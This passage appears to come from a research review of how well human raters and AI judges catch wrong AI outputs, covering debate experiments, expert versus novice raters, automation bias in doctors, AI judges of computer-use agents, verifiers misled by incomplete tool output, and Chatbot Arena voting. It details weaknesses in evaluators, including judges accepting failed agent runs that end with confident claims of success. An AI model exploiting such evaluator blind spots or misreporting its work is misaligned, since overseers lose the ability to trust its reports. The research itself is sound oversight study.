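Unlike judges of a story they have never seen, raters of real AI outputs often have a reason to favour one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from AI advisers. The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with relevant reference sources to cite.

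Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The small average change under consultancy hides two large ones. The paper gives results separately for right and wrong consultants, depending on whether they agreed with the judge's first answer, and these can be combined:

| | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant defending the truth (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
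| Consultant defending the wrong answer (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

Judges moved about as far towards a consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges accepted it 63% of the time, compared with 30% for the wrong side in a debate.

When the consultant's answer was wrong, people with mainstream views accepted it more often than sceptics did (71% against 53%, by the same arithmetic). Debate's advantage over consultancy was also clearer among people with mainstream views (15 points) than among sceptics (5 points, which could be chance). Someone can hold the mainstream view that masks work without knowing whether a particular claim about cloth masks is true.

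*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, argue about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the 507 participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

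Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. The percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 people. Their starting accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could come from people who gave up a false belief and then guessed. The final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 48.8%.

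Two other groups read the same kind of debate and then discussed the question, one group with other people and the other with AI models. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after the debate. This gain is smaller but more convincing, because it comes from over 300 people and the final accuracy is well above chance. The discussions afterwards raised accuracy hardly any further. The gold labels are less certain than in the story experiments, because the researchers wrote the statements and no domain expert checked them.

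### Does debate work by supplying missing information?

The AI judges in the same study mostly gained nothing from debate, although Khan and colleagues' AI judges had gained a lot. Carro and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. They didn't vary what judges knew, so their experiment doesn't test this. (They also suggest that debate may work best when debaters are more capable than the judge, but not by too much. They call that interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.)

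The results for human judges fit the explanation. The last column below is the share of the initial errors that debate removed.

| | Accuracy before or without debate | Accuracy with debate | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | 60% | 88% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 63% | 70% | 19% |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate group | 41% | 58% | 28% |
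| Carro and colleagues, all three groups | 48% | 59% | 20% |

Rahman and colleagues also found that debate was less likely to correct judges who were more confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those whose confidence was below 40 out of 100, 50% of those between 40 and 70, and 33% of those above 70. Carro and colleagues likewise found a slightly larger gain among less confident judges, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither study assigned judges their confidence levels, so the claims they felt sure about may also have differed in other ways.

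But in the story experiments, unlike the other two, the judges lacked information and the advisers could also prove part of what they said. The software verified every quotation that matched the story, whereas Carro and colleagues' debaters had no comparable way to prove a claim. Khan and colleagues stress that their results apply only where debaters can present verified evidence. Without it, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one could not tell. When Khan and colleagues removed quotations from the debates shown to an AI judge, its accuracy fell.

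So a judge's ignorance can't be enough by itself to make debate useful. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that debate helps when it gives judges information they lack and can check. The accuracy of confident verdicts also fits this claim. Among debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 94% were right in Khan and colleagues' experiment, compared with 74% in Carro and colleagues'.

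An experiment could separate the two factors by varying them independently on the same questions, letting some judges read the source beforehand and including verified quotations in some debates. None of these studies did that with human judges.

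## Comparisons of experts and non-experts

The judges in the debate experiments needed advisers because they couldn't read the source. Raters who know the subject might not need advisers, or might at least recognize a bad argument. Researchers can't easily establish whether experts accept fewer wrong AI outputs, because they can't assign expertise at random, and experts may also differ from non-experts in age, pay, motivation and familiarity with AI.

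Researchers can still control what advice each person sees. If they give both experts and novices some right and some wrong advice, they can measure fairly well how much the wrong advice harms each group, but the difference between the groups is weaker evidence about the effect of expertise.

The word "expertise" also covers knowledge of the answer's subject, practice at rating many outputs of the same kind, and knowledge of how AI systems fail, for example by inventing references. A rater may have one of these without the others. A chemistry professor may know the subject thoroughly but have never rated an AI answer or seen a model make up a citation.

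### When searching can't replace knowledge

Rein, Hou and colleagues tested how far time and web access can make up for missing subject knowledge in *GPQA* (2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. Other people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, although they could use any website except AI assistants and spent over half an hour per question on average.

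These people answered the questions themselves instead of judging an AI's answers, but we can use the figures to estimate how well they could have judged. Suppose an AI gets 140 of 200 such questions right, and a rater checks each answer by working out their own. Suppose also that the rater's mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options.

| | Right AI answers the rater disagrees with | Wrong AI answers the rater disagrees with | Share of disagreements that reveal an AI error |
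|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert, 34% accurate | 92 of 140 | 47 of 60 | 34% |
| Specialist, 65% accurate | 49 of 140 | 53 of 60 | 52% |

Since 30% of the AI's answers are wrong, a non-expert's disagreement is almost no help in judging whether a particular answer is wrong. Half an hour with the web barely raised $q$, the chance of a right verdict after a check in the checking formula.

The gap between experts and non-experts is probably wider on these questions than on most, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that non-experts got wrong. The comparison is still fairer than most, because the non-experts were specialists in other fields and so probably resembled the experts in general ability and motivation.

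### Radiologists with different levels of experience

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, although the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

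| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much more often than the others and followed right ones at least as often. They seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, because wariness alone would also have made them follow fewer right suggestions. Even so, they rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

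The 27 radiologists were split into three groups, so each percentage depends on only a few people. The groups may also have differed in age and in how they regarded new software. But they shared a profession and were doing a familiar task, so they probably differed less in other ways than professionals and people recruited online do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often.

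### Tutors who trusted all advice less

Raters who accept wrong advice less often don't always have better judgement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific in *AI Knows Best?*. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively after the student solved a maths problem. Effective praise recognises something specific, such as the student's effort, so a bare "good job" doesn't count.

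Everyone judged 20 responses without AI and 20 with each of four displays. One display showed only a label from OpenAI's GPT-4 saying whether the praise was effective. The others added a written explanation, highlighted words or both. The researchers selected the items so that 16 of every 20 labels were right. These are the results for people who saw only the label:

| | Tutors | Prolific participants |
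|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right label | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Accepted a wrong label | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| *Derived:* discrimination, $d'$ | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| *Derived:* acceptance bias, $c$ | −0.62 | −0.90 |

The tutors were more sceptical of the AI and accepted fewer of its labels, both wrong and right. The two groups were equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones, and the same calculation gives them almost equal values of $d'$ with each of the other displays.

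The tutors' scepticism was a disadvantage here because most of the labels were right, though with this display the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. At these acceptance rates, the tutors would have been more accurate than the other group only if fewer than about 57% of the labels had been right.

Tutors and Prolific participants differed significantly in how often they accepted wrong labels with three of the four displays. With the fourth, a written explanation without highlighting, tutors accepted 75.0% of wrong labels and Prolific participants 79.7%, which is not a significant difference. The paper's overall averages for over-reliance, 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for Prolific participants, include the condition without AI, where there was no label to rely on. Without that condition, the averages are about 70% and 80%.

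Without AI, tutors erred on 51.6% of the same kinds of items and Prolific participants on 53.6%, so seeing a wrong label added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the Prolific participants'. Three of every four wrong labels marked good praise as ineffective, so accepting a wrong label usually meant rejecting a good response.

The tutors probably did not have more of the relevant expertise than the Prolific participants. Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the Prolific participants 71.4%. Someone who called every response effective would have been right 65% of the time. Both groups had just completed the same training on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. Both groups also spent only six or seven seconds on each response when they saw just the label, which left little time to apply what they knew.

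Something other than better performance on the task must therefore explain the tutors' lower acceptance. They may have felt more confident because tutoring was their job. They were also much younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39, and may have had different experience of AI. Something other than better performance may also explain why reliance on AI estimates fell with experience among the pathologists described earlier.

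### Experts asked to check an AI's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied experts without a comparison group of novices. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone, from 1 to 5 on ten criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each AI score, and could revise their own.

The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with planted errors, each at least two points from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as catching an error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They gave the same low ratings to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

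Those rates correspond to a $d'$ of about 1.1, so the experts could partly tell good scores from bad ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and only 55% of the four-point errors, which swap the lowest possible score for the highest or the reverse. A neutral rating of 3 counted as a miss, so some experts who missed an error may still have had doubts.

Experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their rating. However, an expert whose score was already sound should keep it after spotting a mistake by the AI. According to the paper, only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the planted score and away from the truth, which would be about 11 of 312 ratings.

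Scoring the videos first therefore seems to have protected experts from being misled, although it may also have made them slow to accept good corrections. A developer who used this procedure but stored only the final scores couldn't tell whether an expert who kept their score thought the AI was wrong. The agreement ratings would show which AI scores to recheck.

The study also shows why a rater's field of expertise matters. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA replicates during a stage called prophase I, when it actually replicates before the division begins. The AI detected the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. They had teaching experience but apparently not enough knowledge of biology, and one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation.

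Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so the 44% applies only to errors that an attentive viewer could find in the material provided. If the meiosis example is typical, the same people would catch far fewer errors that require subject knowledge they lack.

### Knowing what to check

Raters who know a subject well may still not look for every kind of mistake an AI makes. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience to judge a language model's answers about their own papers.

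All ten participants noticed without prompting that the model had misinterpreted their papers. They carefully checked numbers, technical terms and whether information came from the right section. But when the answers included full citations, only one participant deliberately checked them. Others found wrong citations only by accident, including one who noticed mistakes in their own name.

The experts then went through the answers again with a checklist of 34 questions based on errors seen in earlier answers, including questions about citations. More of them now found invented citation details (eight people in the paper's table, but five named in its text). Nobody reread the answers without the checklist, so the experts might have found some of these errors just by rereading. The list was long enough to tire the experts.

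Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts overlooked citations because they didn't know that language models often invent them and because checking them takes time. Seven of the ten experts already used language models for research or general questions, so regular use evidently doesn't teach people everything that can go wrong. The study used Mixtral 8x7B, an older and fairly small model, and newer models may make different mistakes. But experts may still fail to check parts of an answer that a human colleague would be unlikely to fabricate.

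A randomised trial of doctors suggests that teaching people how AI fails isn't enough to stop them accepting wrong answers, though it might help. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

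Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the model's original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

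| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

The second group's figures are averages over three flawed cases and three sound ones. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the second group's top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the flawed cases, compared with 90.5% in the group that received the original recommendations.

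Part of this gap arises because doctors who received flawed recommendations missed the help that correct ones would have given them, so the gap overstates the harm from bad advice. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't separate the two effects. In Shaw and Nave's untimed puzzle experiment, which did have such a group, losing good advice accounted for more of the gap than the harm from bad advice did.

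The trial also can't show whether the AI training was useful, because every doctor had received it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. Researchers could test the training's effect fairly easily, because a 20-hour course, unlike a medical degree, can be assigned at random. They could test the checklist for scientists in the same way.

### Practice at rating

There is less evidence on whether practice at rating helps, and the improvement among Jain and colleagues' returning fact-checkers may have had another cause. In an experiment on biased arguments in AI debates, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that participants who reported more expertise were not more accurate.

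Practice without feedback may do little to reduce false acceptances, since a rater who never learns that an accepted answer was wrong has no reason to judge similar answers differently. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of raters the same hundred practice items and showing only one group the correct verdicts.

Researchers could separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of most other differences between people by asking biologists and physicists to rate AI answers in both fields. Each person would be an expert on half of the answers and a non-expert on the other half, while their pay, motivation and familiarity with AI stayed the same. If each group accepted fewer wrong answers in its own field, without also accepting fewer right ones, subject knowledge would be the most likely explanation.

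## AI judges under different conditions

Some comparisons are much easier to make with AI models than with people. For example, a researcher can have a model judge the same answer with and without a source, and nothing carries over from the first judgment to the second. Most of the conditions studied in people have a rough counterpart for AI judges.

| Condition for people | Nearest counterpart for an AI judge | Where the match breaks down |
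|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Reasoning budget, meaning how much the model may write before its verdict | The model processes its whole input whatever the budget |
| Expertise | The model's ability at that kind of task | Models also differ in how readily they accept anything |
| Sources and tools | Evidence in the prompt, and tools the model can use | The model can't leave a document in its prompt unopened, but may give it little weight |
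| Pay and penalties | None | Rewards during training change the judge itself |
| Interface | Instructions, the layout of the input and the form of the verdict | Highlighting saves a person more searching than it saves a model |

A model earns no money and gives up no free time when it checks an answer, so the trade-off in the checking formula doesn't apply to it. A developer can spend more on judging, but the money buys a stronger model or more reasoning, which correspond to a human rater's expertise and time.

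### Strong judges and strict judges

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of AI agents that operate a computer or phone. Each judge read the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, then decided whether the agent had completed the task. Three human annotators independently labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The agents had failed in 579 runs. A harder subset of 284 runs consisted mostly of runs the annotators had disagreed on.

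The table shows four of the judges. The $d'$ values are derived from the published error rates.

| Judge | False acceptance, all runs | False rejection, all runs | $d'$, all runs | False acceptance, hard runs | False rejection, hard runs | $d'$, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 2.6 | 30.3% | 30.2% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 2.8 | 54.5% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
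| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 2.0 | 22.7% | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 2.4 | 82.8% | 9.3% | 0.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy of all 27 judges, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failed runs because it was stricter. It also rejected more than a quarter of the successful runs. GPT-4o, a much older model, accepted four times as many failed runs as GPT-5.2 but was no worse at telling failed runs from successful ones.

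Most judges were lenient. Across all 27, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by about three to one, and the ratio was still about two to one among the strongest judges. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete.

Sun and colleagues also trained their own judge, which is the closest thing here to paying a rater for correct verdicts. They started with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which accepted 40% of failed runs and rejected only 1% of successful ones. They first trained it to imitate verdicts on which several strong judges agreed, then rewarded it for correct verdicts on about 3,100 further runs, most of them failures that it sometimes mistook for successes.

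After training, the judge's false acceptance rate fell to 14%, but its false rejection rate rose to 13%. On these figures, $d'$, which measures how well the judge distinguishes successful runs from failed ones, went from about 2.5 to 2.2, so the judge became stricter but no better at distinguishing them. The first value is rough because the untrained model rejected only about five successful runs. Accuracy still rose by nine points because the untrained model had been far too lenient. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, by contrast, a bonus combined with feedback made people much better at telling right advice from wrong.

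### Long tasks and longer reasoning

Sun and colleagues also ran judges on OSWorld, an existing set of desktop tasks in which checking programs supply the gold labels. Across eight judges, 88% of errors were false acceptances. On runs of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57, and the reported false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37.

That rate appears to be a share of all verdicts, not of failed runs. An accuracy of 0.57 means that 43% of verdicts are wrong, and 88% of 43% is about 38%, close to the reported 0.37. The false acceptance rate as this report defines it must then be higher. It would be 74% if half of the long runs had failed.

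Wrong acceptances as a share of all verdicts also rise when more runs fail, even if the judges stay the same. If judges always accepted 60% of failed runs, this share would rise from 0.20 to 0.37 as the failure rate rose from 33% to 62%. Failed runs were much longer than successful ones in the OSReward set, so a higher failure rate may explain part of the increase on OSWorld. The checking programs can also be wrong, so some of the judges' "errors" may be correct verdicts.

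Sun and colleagues attribute the increase to the last five screenshots being unable to confirm that an agent completed a long task. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on OSWorld. When they varied the number of screenshots from one to 16 on their own runs, accuracy changed by only two or three points, with no trend.

The agent's own account of its work had more influence. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of their verdicts. Judges need this text, but relying on it can lead them to accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. The human fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness when they saw an AI's reasoning and verdict.

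More reasoning helped only slightly:

| Judge | Reasoning settings compared | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Off and on | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off and on | 0.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Very high and maximum | 0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very high and maximum | 0.4 points |

Sun and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning helps strong judges least, but their comparison is uneven because the two Claude models were already reasoning at a very high setting. GPT-5.5, which is as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6, gained 1.4 points between its medium and very high settings. A gain of 0.4 points is only about four runs out of 1,019. The results don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so extra reasoning could have reduced false acceptances by more or less than the accuracy figures suggest.

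### Evidence that hides its own gaps

An AI judge often sees only the text a tool returned, not what the tool did. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 had 4,772 matches, but the tool fetched at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". An assistant that reads this may tell the user that the archive holds exactly 20 such documents, and a verifier that sees only the same output cannot detect the error.

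Jeffries wrote 40 false answers based on gaps of this kind and showed each one to three AI verifiers twice, once with the original output and once with an output that supplied the missing information. Three groups of cases concerned how much text the tool had searched, how many results it had left out, and whether a page number was an estimate. In these groups, the verifiers accepted the false answers all 90 times with the original output and never with the complete one.

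The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and the false answers in the fourth group gave a document number as a scan number. Labelling the numbers reduced acceptances only slightly, from 18 out of 30 to 14.

Another test varied both the question and the evidence. Two verifiers judged each of 46 false answers that AI assistants had written themselves.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
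|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% accepted | 61% accepted |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% accepted | 0% accepted |

Adding the facts is close to giving a judge a reference answer, because the facts directly contradict the false claim. Yet verifiers given the facts accepted most of the false answers when asked only whether the answer was supported. Asking whether the answer was correct didn't help without the facts, as the model of raters who lack information predicts. A developer who changed only the question would have concluded that its wording doesn't matter.

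Every answer in these tests was false, so the tests can't show whether the verifiers would also have rejected more true answers. Besides facts, the complete outputs included instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a search term was absent. Jeffries also built the cases from known faults in a single system, so the results come from a stress test and don't estimate how often verifiers fail in practice.

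Evidence shown to an AI judge may not affect its verdict. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) edited images so that a false claim about each image became true, then checked whether nine AI judges changed their verdicts. In the main tests, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to features it could otherwise read. Khanbayov and Kurban warn that such a judge may have misread the edited image rather than ignored it.

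### A checklist that made a judge more lenient

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Queries to Insights*, tried to reduce false acceptances with better instructions in a system that turns questions about road crashes into database queries. An AI judge checked whether the question, the query and the result matched, because a query can run without error and still compute the wrong thing, such as crashes per month when the user asked about seasons.

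The researchers ran three versions of the judge on the same 297 outputs, 55 of which were wrong. The second version also received official definitions of the database fields. The third had to work through a checklist that tied its assessment to the evidence.

| Version | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted | *Derived:* $d'$ | *Derived:* $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 of 55 (60.0%) | 225 of 242 (93.0%) | 1.22 | −0.86 |
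| Field definitions | 31 of 55 (56.4%) | 228 of 242 (94.2%) | 1.41 | −0.87 |
| Evidence checklist | 51 of 55 (92.7%) | 239 of 242 (98.8%) | 0.79 | −1.85 |

The checklist made the judge accept nearly every output. The checklist version must have accepted at least 18 of the 22 wrong outputs that the original version had rejected, too many to plausibly be due to chance, even with only 55 wrong outputs in the sample. The fall in $d'$ is much less certain, because the checklist version rejected only seven outputs in total. Overall accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%, which does not show how many more wrong outputs the judge accepted.

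Zhu and colleagues didn't establish why the checklist had this effect. The judge, Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B, was a small model that had also written the queries. A small model may fill in a checklist by finding something to support each item, and a model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. A stronger or independent judge might have used the same checklist well. The checklist in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, by contrast, may have helped human experts.

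The field definitions prevented only two false acceptances, which could be chance. They helped the judge catch a query about motorcycles that used the field for bicycles, for example. When Zhu and colleagues used this version of the judge to send queries back for correction, the system's accuracy on all 300 questions rose from 80.7% to 83.0%. They had designed this version after studying failures on the same questions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

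### A critic that the judge can check

In the debate experiments with hidden stories, advisers supplied information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic also helps a judge that can see the whole problem. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model could agree or disagree with the solution and explain why.

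The critic reduced false acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. False rejection stayed about the same in those three, so the judges weren't simply rejecting more answers indiscriminately. The critic made no detectable difference in the other two pairings.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help a judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, for example, the judge can check that one case instead of searching for a fault, much as a link to the right page helped law students check a court filing. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and judges did far less checking of their own once they had a critique.

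Both conditions failed in those two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The three successful pairings also had the most capable models, so general ability could explain the difference in results. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their conditions as a hypothesis. They don't claim that it holds for work without a definite right answer.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and adding rebuttals produced no measurable improvement. A second round of arguments also didn't help the human judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment.

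### Why AI judges can't stand in for people

Direct comparisons between people and models on the same items are the best guide to whether one can replace the other. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) compares them on replies from a chatbot that had access to a user's earlier conversations. (This is not the Liu whose team studied biased arguments in debates.) For instance, a user might first ask for online classes only and later accept a mix of online and in-person ones. A reply can go wrong by ignoring a preference that still applies or by following one that no longer does.

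Two graduate students and several AI judges assessed replies from the same 100 scenarios. A judge counted as recognising an error only after saying which way the reply was wrong, so some of the misses below are wrong diagnoses rather than false acceptances.

| Judge | Recognised an ignored preference | Recognised an overused preference | Rejected a correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of two) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
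| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |

The people were much better than the models at noticing when a reply ignored a preference, but no better at noticing overuse. Kimi K2.5 recognised overuse more often than the people did, but it also rejected about five times as many correct replies, so part of its lead may come from a general tendency to reject replies. The human figures come from only two people, who differed by 12.5 points on overuse. Even so, a developer who used these models to estimate how often people miss errors would be wrong by very different amounts for the two kinds of error.

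Changes to the interface can also affect people and models differently. Liu and colleagues highlighted the relevant parts of the conversation, and error recognition rose by only 1.5 to 4 points in the four models with published results. A highlighted route had a large effect on people solving hard mazes. Highlighting saves people the effort of searching, but a model has already processed the whole conversation and may still misjudge what a preference implies. When asked to list the relevant evidence before giving a verdict, the models recognised more errors but also rejected more correct replies, so they became stricter without clearly judging better.

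The response format had a larger effect. When a model scored replies one at a time, it gave the correct reply the higher score in 63.0% of pairs and gave both replies the same score in another 35.9%. When it saw both replies together and chose the better one, it was right 89.0% of the time. The 89.0% figure can't be used to predict how well the model will judge a single answer, because comparing two replies helps reveal the error.

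AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of the top three models was only about one point more accurate than the best model alone, although at least one of the judges was right on 99% of the runs. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' human fact-checkers was 5.5 points more accurate than the average individual. The two comparisons use different tasks and baselines, but they suggest that judges on an AI panel may be less independent of one another than those on a human panel of the same size.

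Findings about missing evidence should carry over to people better than findings about effort. Neither a person nor a model can use a fact that is missing from the evidence and can't be inferred, so Jeffries's results on incomplete search counts probably apply to human raters who see the same text. A model's gain from a larger reasoning budget doesn't show how much a person would gain from ten more minutes, because the person might spend them opening a source, testing a program or resting.

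## Raters and users in deployed systems

Outside experiments, the people who judge AI outputs include paid annotators, anonymous voters on comparison sites, ordinary users and professionals who sign off work. Records from these settings show what people approved and sometimes how long they took, but rarely whether the approved output was right. We can therefore learn much more from them about the conditions in which people judge than about the mistakes they make.

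### Paid annotators

Developers publish little about how they employ raters, so most of the evidence on time limits comes from workers who spoke to journalists. One rater of Google's Gemini told the Guardian that her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, according to the report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes at an ordinary pace, which leaves 13 for checking. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers spent about four minutes on each sentence, so at their pace she could have checked three sentences out of perhaps 25.

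Some raters had less time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports, citing a Bloomberg investigation, that people judging Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, sometimes had as little as three minutes. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Under that rule, a rater who checks one more claim risks losing the payment for the whole task.

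Pay varies widely. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google's American raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions rates above $50 for some work on ChatGPT.

Information about raters' expertise is incomplete. According to Android Authority, Gemini raters historically had instructions to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic hired mainly American crowdworkers for an early assistant, picking the most prolific and not filtering them by label quality. Choosing prolific workers may favour people who judge quickly. For the later Claude 3 and Claude 4 models, the survey quotes only a general statement that Anthropic works with data-work platforms.

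Some paid raters don't try to judge correctly. International Business Times, relaying an investigation by 404 Media, reports that a contractor who had worked for several firms admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The article also says that reviewers on OpenAI projects look for signs that a rater used AI, such as repetitive phrasing or unusually fast work. Reviewers may catch cheating this way, but they won't learn whether an honest rater accepted a wrong answer.

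Workers with complaints are more likely to talk to journalists, so these accounts can't establish what is typical. The harm from accepting a wrong answer also depends on how the developer uses the rating. According to Futurism, Google told the Guardian that its raters' feedback helps measure its systems but doesn't directly affect its models. If so, these raters' mistakes would distort Google's evaluations rather than its training.

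### Anonymous voters

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site, type any question they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Voters have no rubric to follow and need not give sources. They get free use of the models instead of pay.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on the platform by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, so few of them can have had much practice. In Anthropic's early dataset, by contrast, 143 people produced over 338,000 conversations. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Voters choose their own questions, so some will already know the answer and others will be asking because they don't.

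Two average answers total roughly 400 words, which take well over a minute to read. If voters spend only about a minute on each comparison, as Wen and colleagues suggest, many can't have read both answers in full.

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by asking graduate students to rejudge a random sample of the comparisons. The students didn't know which models had written the answers, checked facts with tools such as a search engine, and took three to five minutes per comparison. GPT-4-Turbo was the stronger model in both pairings.

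| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agreed with first student | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agreed with second student | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Students agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among students | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

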